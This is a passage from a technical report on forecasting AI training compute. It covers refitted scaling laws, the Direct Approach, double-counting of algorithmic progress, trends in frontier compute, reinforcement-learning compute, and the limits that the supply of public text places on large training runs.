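They call k the model's k-performance. A forecaster chooses the k that a task requires, solves for the reducible loss, L − E, and then uses the loss law to find the compute. For Chinchilla, the refitted law gives a reducible loss of 0.157 nats, so an ideal judge would need about 11 tokens to identify its text. With a slowdown of 53, a person would need about 600 tokens.

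Epoch AI built a forecasting model on this method, using scientific research as the transformative task. It based k on the length of a scientific manuscript, about 5,600 tokens, with an 80% range from 2,000 to 222,000, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 21,000. The slowdown factor has a median of 53 and comes from an internal poll. Epoch AI calls it perhaps the most subjective input, because no one had yet measured it reliably.

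The table gives the compute requirement at that slowdown, first with the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published and then with the refitted ones.

| Tokens before detection (k) | Reducible loss needed, nats | Published law, FLOP | Refitted law, FLOP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.047 | 3 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^26 | 50-fold |
| 5,600 | 0.017 | 2 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^29 | 120-fold |
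| 21,000 | 0.0044 | 1 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^32 | 400-fold |
| 222,000 | 0.00042 | 5 × 10^41 | 2 × 10^38 | 3,400-fold |

The refit lowers the compute requirement for two reasons, which matter about equally at the midpoint. First, the irreducible loss is higher, so existing models are already closer to it. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.157 nats under the refit and 0.247 under the published law. Second, the exponent is steeper, and this effect grows as the target gets more demanding.

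Cutting the reducible loss tenfold takes 10^(1/γ) times the compute, where γ is the loss exponent for compute. That is 6.5 orders of magnitude at the published exponent of 0.155 and 5.6 at the refitted 0.178, so the refit lowers the compute needed by a factor of about seven. If compute budgets grow fivefold a year, the tenfold cut would take 9.2 years under the published law and 8.0 under the refit.

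Other measurements, however, imply that more compute is needed. At an exponent of 0.1, close to what Porian and colleagues found, the same cut takes ten orders of magnitude more compute and more than 14 years. Starting from Chinchilla's reducible loss under the refit, an exponent of 0.1 would raise the requirement for k = 21,000 from 3 × 10^32 to about 10^39 FLOP. The refit does correct the Direct Approach, but the remaining uncertainty about γ is larger than the correction.

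The calculations also extrapolate the law very far. At k = 21,000, the compute required under the refit is almost nine orders of magnitude above Chinchilla's. The reducible loss there is 0.0044 nats, much less than the refit's standard error of 0.03 for E. Barnett and Besiroglu warn that the law comes from one kind of model and one dataset, and they consider the choice of k an even larger source of uncertainty.

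At the low end of k, the refitted requirement equals Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. If the method, the slowdown factor and the refit are all correct, the largest training runs can already meet the most lenient version of the target. However, the slowdown factor of 53 used here was not measured, and a factor of 250 would raise the requirement by almost four orders of magnitude.

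Epoch AI made two allowances that reduce the effect of any revision. It gave both α and β a standard deviation of 0.05, so the refitted β of 0.366 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the central value of 0.28. It also treated the requirement as an upper bound, because a model may be competent at a task well before its work looks human. It therefore moved every requirement two sevenths of the way toward 10^25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, which shrinks the 400-fold reduction to about 70-fold. Its post also lists A as 306, where Hoffmann and colleagues have 406.4. Taken literally, that lowers the published-law requirements by a further factor of 2.3.

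Epoch AI's model gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, based on these inputs and its projections of spending, hardware and algorithms. The post presents this date as an illustration of what extrapolation implies, not as its authors' overall view.

### Reallocation as algorithmic progress

Changing how developers divide compute between parameters and tokens counts as an algorithmic improvement when it lowers the compute needed to reach a given loss. Forecasts of effective compute usually include a separate trend for such improvements. If forecasters estimate that trend from language models trained before and after 2022, it already includes the gain from reallocation, so also lowering the compute requirement for the same reason counts that gain twice.

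*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates the compute-equivalent gain from algorithmic progress. If an old method needs compute C to reach a given loss and a new method needs C/f, the gain is f. The paper lets f depend on C, whereas most earlier work treated it as one number.

One study estimates that algorithms had become 3,360 times more efficient since 2012 at a compute budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which it treats as typical of notable models in 2023. The baseline for this comparison is the LSTM, the network design that preceded the transformer in language modelling.

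| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer with the 2020 allocation | 352 |
| From the 2020 to the 2022 allocation | 3.7 |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |

The first two factors make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and reallocation alone makes up about 16%. The factor of 352 is the least certain, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated it from models of only 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. Changing the difference between the two loss exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485 to 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the reallocation factor instead of measuring it in an experiment. They assumed the published 2022 formula is true, used it to find the loss under the 2020 allocation, and then worked out how much compute an optimal run would need to reach that loss.

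Under the 2020 allocation, tokens grow only as C^0.27, so the token term of the 2022 formula falls as C^(−0.27 × 0.28), or C^(−0.076). This is about half as fast as the reducible loss falls under optimal training. The two allocations nearly coincide at around 10^19 FLOP. Above that, the gain from optimal allocation keeps growing, eventually as roughly the square root of compute. The next table shows values of Gundlach and colleagues' formula at several compute budgets, along with values recalculated using the refitted constants.

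| Training compute, FLOP | Gain, published law | Gain, refitted law |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10^21 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| 10^24 | 18 | 8 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 270 | 70 |

The values come from the full formula. The paper also includes a simpler power law for large budgets, but at 10^23 FLOP it gives 3.0 instead of 7.3. At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the refitted gain is about twice the 30-fold waste in the previous section, because Gundlach and colleagues' version of the 2020 allocation trains a larger model on fewer tokens.

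Few developers followed the 2020 allocation exactly, so they gained less from abandoning it. At PaLM's compute, the published law gives a 26-fold gain over the 2020 allocation. But PaLM was much smaller than that allocation recommends, and an optimal run would have reduced compute by a factor of only 3.6, or 1.7 under the refit. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear which rule a developer used, and they don't present their figure as causal evidence. The efficiency of the models developers trained is a better starting point for a forecast than that of a rule they only partly followed.

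Gundlach and colleagues compare their total with an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues, who found that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of 2.83 a year. At that rate, a 3.7-fold gain equals about 15 months of progress, and the refitted 2.4-fold gain equals about ten. Hilton had similarly argued in his reply to Kokotajlo that the better allocation would shorten a forecast by several years only if it added several years of progress beyond what the forecaster already expected, and he thought it fell far short of that.

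The simplest way to avoid counting the gain twice is to give the requirement and the trend the same starting date. Epoch AI states its requirement in terms of 2023 algorithms, which already include the 2022 allocation, and adds only later progress. A forecaster who starts from 2020 algorithms should instead leave the requirement at its 2020 level and count the improvement only in the trend.

Forecasts that fix the model size overstate the savings from algorithmic progress if they apply the full trend. Researchers measure this progress by the compute needed to reach a fixed performance, and part of it consists of reaching the same performance with a smaller model. That part doesn't apply to a forecast that fixes the model at 3 × 10^14 parameters, and the revised data rule increases the compute such a model needs.

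Because the gain grows with compute, it can also look like continuing progress when no one has invented anything. Between 10^24 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the advantage over the 2020 allocation rises from 18 to 270 under the published law, although neither allocation changes. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured rate of progress therefore depends on the method chosen for comparison. A developer who already trains compute-optimally gains nothing from switching to the 2022 allocation at any budget.

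## Extrapolating the growth of frontier training compute

A forecast that extends the trend in training compute depends on measurements of past runs and on the assumption that growth continues. It does not require choosing a model size or a target loss, so scaling exponents do not enter the projection directly. However, developers rarely publish the compute they used, and some methods of estimating it depend on the exponents.

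### Estimating the compute of one run

Epoch AI's *Estimation* documents how the institute fills the gaps in its database of AI models. If a developer has published a model's parameter count and number of training tokens, Epoch AI estimates training compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, counting repeated text every time the model processes it. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, N includes only the active parameters.

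Without those numbers, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the utilization, which is the fraction of peak speed that a run achieves. Utilization is typically 30% to 50% in large runs. For example, OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. That chip can perform 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second, so at 30% utilization the total is

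2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

When the hardware is also secret, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores. It fits curves of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses them to find the compute that would explain a new model's scores. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Daniel Filan how his team estimated the training compute of Gemini Ultra, a large Google model released in 2023. Guesses about Google's hardware and comparisons of test scores both suggested around 5 × 10^25 FLOP, but he warned that the figure could be off by a factor of five.

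Epoch AI labels each record by its likely error. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. At fivefold growth a year, a 30-fold error equals 2.1 years of growth.

### From single runs to a growth rate

Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it came out, though some of its analyses use the top five. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date, and the slope is the growth rate.

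Release dates are a practical choice because outsiders often don't know when training began. Sevilla told Filan that models still inside a company could be two to four times as large as the public ones. If compute grows fivefold a year, that gap would put public releases five to ten months behind private training.

The slope depends on which models go into the fit. Epoch AI compared several selections of models in 2024, using data up to May.

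| Models in the fit | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | From 2010 | 4.1-fold | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| All notable models | From February 2022 | 4.4-fold | 1.5 to 11.8 |
| Top 10 | From 2010 | 5.3-fold | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Top 10, without two AlphaGo systems | After 2018 | 4.2-fold | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Top 10, with them | After 2018 | 3.3-fold | 2.8 to 4.1 |
| Notable language models | From June 2017 | 9.5-fold | 7.4 to 12.2 |
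| Top 10 language models | After mid-2020 | 5.0-fold | 3.1 to 7.3 |

The rate of 9.5 mostly reflects language models catching up with the rest of the field. They started small and grew very quickly until about GPT-3, after which the largest grew at roughly the same rate as other frontier models. A forecaster who extended the faster rate beyond 2020 would have projected far too much compute.

Epoch AI tested growth rates of fourfold and fivefold a year by projecting forward from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. For March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the two rates give 1 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25. For Gemini Ultra in December 2023, the rates give 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25, and Epoch AI's estimate again falls between them.

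Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, the rate used in earlier sections, with a 90% interval of four to six. It also estimates that compute among the top five models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. In the 2024 analysis, the intervals come from refitting the line to random resamples of the models, so they don't account for errors that many recent estimates share. If the estimates drifted upward over six years until they were three times too high, true growth would be 4.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, close to the interval's lower bound of four.

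### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Training compute grows because developers use more chips, run them for longer and buy faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each component for frontier models since 2018.

| Component | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
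| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale. The three rates multiply to 3.6-fold growth a year, while training compute in the same data grew 4.2-fold a year. They differ because the records for each component cover different models. When Epoch AI used only models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Utilization may have added another 10% a year, but only 22 models had an estimate for it.

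These rates describe the 4.2-fold trend for frontier models of all kinds, so they don't exactly account for the fivefold trend. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models grew 1.4-fold a year since 2020. More and faster chips must then account for about 3.6-fold growth a year. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow at that slower rate.

### The largest run with a public estimate

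Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a newer *New York Times* calculation that puts GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at about twice that, or just under 10^27 FLOP.

The hardware method gives a rough check. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days, but names no source for the duration. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* identifies the chips as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If each chip performs 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and utilization is 30% to 50%, the total is between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. At 8-bit precision the chips are twice as fast, which doubles both ends of the range. The newspaper's figure is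 consistent with this estimate, though it may come from the same hardware reports.

If the figure is right, GPT-6 Astra is below the trend. Starting from GPT-3, fivefold annual growth gives about 7 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, and fourfold gives 1.8 × 10^27. The figure for GPT-6 Astra implies growth of about 3.6-fold a year. The same calculation for Grok 4, released in July 2025, gives 4.3-fold.

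This could mean that growth has slowed, but two endpoints are weak evidence. GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, which lowers any growth rate measured from it, and a bigger run may exist without a public estimate. If GPT-6 Astra's true training compute were three times the estimate, its growth rate since GPT-3 would also be 4.3-fold a year. Slower growth lengthens every delay in a forecast. A tenfold change in the compute requirement moves the date by 1.8 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, compared with 1.4 years at fivefold.

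### How the exponents divide a growing budget

The revised exponents change how developers should divide each compute budget between parameters and training tokens, but not how fast those budgets grow. If compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, the optimal number of parameters grows by a × g orders of magnitude and the optimal number of tokens by (1 − a) × g, where a is the allocation exponent. If compute grows fivefold a year for five years, it rises 3,125-fold. Under the 2020 law, the optimal use of that increase is 360 times as many parameters and 9 times as many tokens, while an exponent of 0.5 gives 56 times as many of each.

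In the post that estimated PaLM's wasted compute, Nardo also examined how developers had divided their budgets between parameters (N) and tokens (D) before the 2022 law. Nardo used Sevilla and colleagues' collection of 73 language models published between January 2018 and August 2022, 45 of which had figures for both N and D, and fitted straight lines to the logarithms of N, D and N × D against publication date. N × D, which is proportional to compute, grew 6.8-fold a year.

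Nardo then assumed the same growth in compute and calculated how N and D would have grown if every developer had followed one of the two laws. The last row of the table repeats the calculation with Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted exponent.

| Allocation | Parameters, growth per year | Tokens, growth per year | Allocation exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers did | 3.0-fold | 2.3-fold | 0.57 |
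| 2020 law | 4.1-fold | 1.7-fold | 0.73 |
| 2022 law, as published | 2.4-fold | 2.8-fold | 0.46 |
| 2022 law, refitted | 2.7-fold | 2.5-fold | 0.51 |

Nardo was surprised that developers had followed neither law, since the 2020 law was widely accepted. The refit makes the result more striking, because the actual growth rates are much closer to the 2022 law than to the 2020 law. These growth rates were nearly right, and the main error was that models of this period were trained on too few tokens for their size.

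Token counts varied much more across all the models in the regression than among the few largest. This is why the regression also seems to conflict with the largest models of 2020 and 2021, whose developers put almost all additional compute into model size.

### Why parameter counts make a poor trend

Before the 2022 law, some forecasters extrapolated parameter counts directly. Nardo criticizes one such analysis, by Sevilla and two colleagues, which used parameter counts partly because the 2020 results had presented them as an important driver of performance. When developers divide compute differently between parameters and data, the old parameter trend no longer tracks compute or performance.

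Extended to January 2026, Nardo's compute trend reaches 7 × 10^25 FLOP and the parameter trend reaches 3.2 trillion parameters. For the same compute, the 2020 law gives 17 trillion parameters, the published 2022 law 450 billion and the refitted law 850 billion. The four forecasts of model size therefore vary almost 40-fold for the same compute.

A change in how developers split compute between parameters and tokens can also look like a slowdown. Nardo predicted that once developers adopted the 2022 law, parameter counts would drop at once and then grow more slowly, while token counts would jump and then grow faster. By Nardo's equations, a typical model of April 2022 would shrink from about 50 billion parameters to 16 billion, and developers would need 15 months of compute growth to return to the old size. Anyone counting parameters would see this as lost progress, even though compute had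 grown as usual and models had improved. Chinchilla, for example, had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but higher test scores.

The same problem affects forecasts of when models will reach a given size. At the growth in compute that Nardo measured, a thousandfold increase in parameters takes 4.9 years under the 2020 law, 6.3 years on the historical trend and 7.0 years under the refitted law. A forecaster who wants such a date should project compute and then apply an allocation law.

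### Indirect effects on the measured trend

Exponents can still affect the trend through the estimates behind it. If an analyst knows only a model's parameter count, the compute estimate needs an assumed ratio of tokens to parameters, r:

C = 6rN²

For a given parameter count, an error in r, the number of training tokens per parameter, causes the same proportional error in estimated compute. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and used 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. An analyst who assumed 20 tokens per parameter would estimate 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, almost 12 times too much. For a rumoured model with 2 trillion active parameters, 20 tokens per parameter gives 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, whereas the 2020 constants give about 4 × 10^24. These estimates differ by a factor of 120, equivalent to about three years of growth at fivefold per year.

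Errors in the estimates change the slope only if they are off by a larger factor in some years than in others, which is likely here because the usual ratio changed in 2022. If the estimates were correct at the start of a five-year period but ten times too high at the end, measured growth of fivefold a year would correspond to true growth of only 3.2-fold.

Estimates of training compute from test scores can also be wrong when models differ in efficiency. A curve fitted to models with too many parameters for their compute, such as Gopher, would overestimate Chinchilla's compute, because Chinchilla scores higher with the same compute. Epoch AI reduces this error by fitting the curve only to models of similar efficiency. For leading language models of 2024, it used only those about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family or better.

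The exponents may also affect how much developers are willing to spend. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending, so a change in the expected return on compute could alter the trend, though the direction is unclear. For a run with ten times Chinchilla's training compute, the 2020 compute law predicts an 11% lower loss and the refitted law only 2.7%, which weakens the case for a larger run. But the 2022 allocation also gives developers a better model for the same money, and the model is smaller and so costs less to run, which could make larger investments more attractive.

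Compute growth did not obviously change after the 2022 law appeared in March 2022. Epoch AI's growth rate for notable models was 4.4-fold from February 2022, compared with 4.1-fold for the whole period. However, the later estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 11.8, so a large effect in either direction remains possible. Epoch AI did find slowdowns, but it dates them to before the law, around 2018 for frontier models and mid-2020 for language models.

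Sevilla offered Filan other guesses about why growth has been so smooth. Developers may increase scale gradually because a failed run is expensive and they learn from each run how to manage a larger one. They also gain by waiting, since later runs can use better chips and algorithms. Neither explanation involves a scaling exponent. More recently, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* put the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. That spending includes running models for customers, so it only loosely indicates the size of future training runs.

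### Reinforcement learning and the meaning of training compute

The 2020 and 2022 laws describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then adjust the model in post-training, which increasingly uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

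Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, developers found ways to use far more post-training compute productively, which led to "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold and reach the same performance. In its example, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training achieves the performance that previously took $200 million and $2 million, respectively.

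Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes earlier GPT models as roughly 100 times larger than their predecessors, a pattern that would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, instead probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI could gain more from additional post-training than from additional pretraining, but it lacked the time and the post-training data to apply the new methods at the scale of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also cites competition from other developers as a reason not to delay.

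Like GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold annual growth would have given 56 times as much. The fivefold trend still held because it tracks the models trained with the most compute, which were often not the most capable. A forecaster who used it to estimate the training compute of the best available model would have been wrong for most of that period.

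One estimate has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining after eight months and be ten times as large after a year, so this growth would soon run into limits on total compute. Epoch AI therefore expected the gap to close, with GPT-6 probably using more compute than GPT-4.5. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is consistent with that prediction, since Epoch AI thought GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

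Reinforcement learning also complicates the count of operations. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or about 2N operations, and learning from it takes about 6N more. A token that the model both generates and learns from thus requires about 8N operations, while one in a discarded attempt requires about 2N. The formula 6ND assumes 6N operations per token, so it is inaccurate in both cases. Epoch AI had already encountered this problem with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two DeepMind Go systems that used most of their training compute to generate games. Leaving them out raised the estimated growth of frontier compute after 2018 from 3.3-fold to 4.2-fold a year.

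It is also uncertain what counts as part of a training run. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning separately when the developer calls that phase fine-tuning, so two similar runs may have different totals. If a large model writes the training text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. The total excludes failed and exploratory runs, although Epoch AI reports that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's annual spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5.

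Secrecy makes each of these questions harder to answer. For instance, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Claude Opus 4, but labels the figure "Speculative" because it rests on guesses about how far Anthropic scaled up from earlier models. For the closed models of 2026, forecasters often have only a chip count and a rumoured training duration, which give a total that combines pretraining with reinforcement learning.

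The scaling exponents still apply to the pretraining share of training compute. That share was 99% at the old ratio of 100 to 1 between pretraining and reinforcement learning. It is 91% in Epoch AI's $20 million illustration, and half if a developer spends equally on both phases. Moving compute to reinforcement learning reduces model size proportionally less than it reduces the pretraining budget. With 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model of 2.9 trillion parameters. If half of that compute goes to reinforcement learning, the rule gives 2.0 trillion.

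### Revising a trend forecast

Nardo designed the 2022 analysis so that forecasters could repeat it with any later scaling law. The procedure below extends it to complications that have arisen since then. Suppose, for example, that a new study raises the allocation exponent from 0.513 to 0.54, while compute grows fivefold a year.

1. Identify whether the new exponent describes allocation or loss. Check whether the study counted embeddings and which irreducible loss it assumed.
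2. Keep the projected compute as it is. A budget 125 times today's is still three years away.
3. Find the past runs whose compute someone inferred from a parameter count or from test scores. Re-estimate those with the new law and refit the slope if they matter.
4. Multiply the projected compute by the share that goes to pretraining, using a range if the share is unknown.
5. Divide the pretraining compute between parameters and tokens, with constants from the same study as the exponent. If the current model and the pretraining share stay the same, 125 times the compute now gives 13.6 times the parameters instead of 11.9, and 9.2 times the tokens instead of 10.5. Use these figures in place of any separate extrapolation of parameter counts.
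6. Recalculate the compute requirement if the forecast has a fixed target. A compute-optimal model with 1,000 times the parameters now needs about half as much compute as before, so it becomes feasible five months earlier. For a fixed loss, use the new loss exponent and irreducible loss instead.
7. Treat any effect on spending as a separate assumption. At fourfold growth, the 125-fold increase takes 3.5 years, and at sixfold growth it takes 2.7 years. Changing the growth rate within Epoch AI's interval thus moves this date by several months, whereas the new exponent does not move it at all.
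8. Compare the resulting token count and training time with the available data and the longest practical run.

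## Data supply and training time as limits on large runs

A developer that can afford a large run still needs enough text and time to complete it, and the revised exponents affect both. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the optimal number of training tokens grows 1.5-fold a year under the 2020 law and 2.2-fold under the 2022 law, which scales data and model size equally. The supply of text grows far more slowly. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites statistics showing roughly linear growth in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

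### The stock of public text

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* puts the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate comes from a 2022 paper of the same name by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, who thoroughly revised the paper in 2024. They start with the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they get a median of 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

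The paper then adjusts its estimate for quality and repetition. Developers can train on only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making their models worse. Training on the same text several times increases its effective amount three- to fivefold. The geometric means of these two ranges give about 400 trillion tokens, the paper's figure. Epoch AI's summary uses a range of two to five for repetition, which brings the result close to 300 trillion.

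The 300 trillion tokens therefore correspond to roughly 80 trillion distinct tokens, each used about four times. Raising the figure to allow for repeated data would count the repetition twice.

Villalobos and colleagues also estimate that the whole web, including closed platforms, contains 3,100 trillion tokens of text before any adjustment. They base this on the number of internet users and how much those users write. They expect the indexed web to grow by at most 10% a year.

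### The compute at which the text runs out

At 20 tokens per parameter, N = D/20, so the budget that uses D tokens is

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D²

For 300 trillion tokens, this gives 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues give 5 × 10^28 because they use 400 trillion tokens.

For the same number of tokens, inverting the 2020 formula D = 2 × 10^10 × C^0.27 gives

C = (3 × 10^14 / 2 × 10^10)^(1/0.27) ≈ 2.9 × 10^15 petaFLOP/s-days

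or 2.5 × 10^35 FLOP. Nardo's version of the 2020 allocation gives 4.5 × 10^35.

| Effective stock, tokens | 20 tokens per parameter, FLOP | Refitted 2022 formula, FLOP | 2020 constants, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 3 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^33 |
| 300 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 | 4 × 10^28 | 2.5 × 10^35 |
| 1,000 trillion | 3 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^37 |

The revision lowers the limit by about seven orders of magnitude, equivalent to ten years of growth at fivefold a year. Forecasters who trusted the 2020 law had little reason to worry about data, because it put the limit at about 10^35 FLOP. That figure is not a realistic forecast, since the law's predictions contradict each other at far less compute.

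New text also raises the compute limit less than it would have under the 2020 law. Doubling the stock of text multiplies the limit by 13 under the 2020 constants, but only by four when models are trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

A budget of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP is about 27 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. The data limit applies only to pretraining, so a developer that puts half its compute into reinforcement learning could use twice as much in total before running out of text.

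The existing stock of text is enough to train a compute-optimal model of at most 15 trillion parameters. Cotra's forecast fixes model size at that of a brain-sized model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, which would need 20 times as much text as exists.

### Repeating the same text

The allowance for repetition comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). The team trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters for up to 1,500 epochs (passes through the same text). In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens.

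Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D in the 2022 formula with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. The fitted constant R*, about 15, sets how quickly repeated text loses value.

| Epochs | Worth in fresh data, as a multiple of U | Value of an average token relative to a fresh one |
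|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 82% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 66% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 37% |
| No limit | 16 | 0% |

Going from four epochs to 16 makes the run four times as long and increases the effective data 2.8-fold. If the developer also makes the model 2.8 times as large to match, the run takes 11 times the compute. It then performs like an optimal run on fresh text with eight times the compute, so most of the added compute still improves the model.

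Repeating data also changes the best way to divide compute between model size and epochs. In the team's fit, additional parameters lose value faster than additional epochs, so epochs should grow somewhat faster than model size. The team tested this with 25 billion distinct tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP. A model with 27% fewer parameters than the 2022 law recommends, trained for more epochs, reached a lower loss than a model of the recommended size.

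It is uncertain how far this extends to frontier runs. The formula never predicts that repetition does harm, yet some of the team's models, including those trained for 44 epochs, got worse partway through training. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) describes a newer law with a penalty for overfitting. The penalty grows with the number of epochs and the size of the model, which is a disadvantage for models with trillions of parameters, but it shrinks as the amount of distinct text grows. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) shows, mathematically for linear regression and experimentally for language models, that larger datasets can be repeated more times before the gains fade. A stock of 80 trillion distinct tokens is about 450 times the largest dataset in the four-epoch comparison, so a limit of four epochs may be too cautious.

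The type of model may matter too. Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden tokens in any order instead of predicting the next one. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that they outperform ordinary language models when data is scarce.

### Larger models on a fixed amount of text

A developer that has run out of text can still add parameters. Epoch AI calls this undertraining and estimates that it can deliver the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of optimal scaling before the gains stop.

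The refitted law gives a similar result. At the optimum, the parameter term makes up 51% of the reducible loss and the token term 49%. With the text fixed, only the parameter term can fall. Using ten times the compute to train a larger model on the same text therefore gives the same loss as an optimal run with 6.5 times the compute. Using a hundred times the compute matches an optimal run with 19 times, and no amount matches one with more than about 57 times. These values are probably too high, since Muennighoff and colleagues found that the benefit of adding parameters beyond what the data supports falls quickly.

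If a forecast fixes the loss, the limited stock of text can make the target unreachable at any compute budget. With 300 trillion tokens, the token term of the refitted law is about 0.01 nats, and the reducible loss can't fall below that. In the Direct Approach, the target based on the length of a scientific manuscript requires a reducible loss of 0.017 nats, which a developer could still reach with a model larger than the optimal size. The target of 21,000 tokens before detection requires 0.0044 nats and about 75 times the available text. These figures depend on a token exponent fitted to runs that used a tiny fraction of this data.

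### Synthetic data, images and private text

Villalobos and colleagues consider model-generated text one of the most promising ways around the data limit. OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, which is more than half the distinct public text of usable quality.

The reviewed evidence on training with model-generated text was mixed. Models trained repeatedly on model output can lose information about human writing, and their output becomes more uniform. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Synthetic data has worked best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, programming and games. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic data alone. It was less clear whether synthetic data would work for ordinary prose.

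Villalobos and colleagues estimate that there are 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, at 30 tokens per image or second of video. Even if each of these tokens were as useful as a token of good text, they would increase the stock of training data only 6.5-fold. That would raise the compute limit about 42-fold, enough for little more than two years of growth at fivefold a year.

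Social media and messaging apps hold about two quadrillion more tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that using them would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but they doubt that developers will do so at scale, because users never agreed to this use, the text is of lower quality, and competing companies control the platforms. Paying people to write is too slow and expensive, since ten million full-time writers would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

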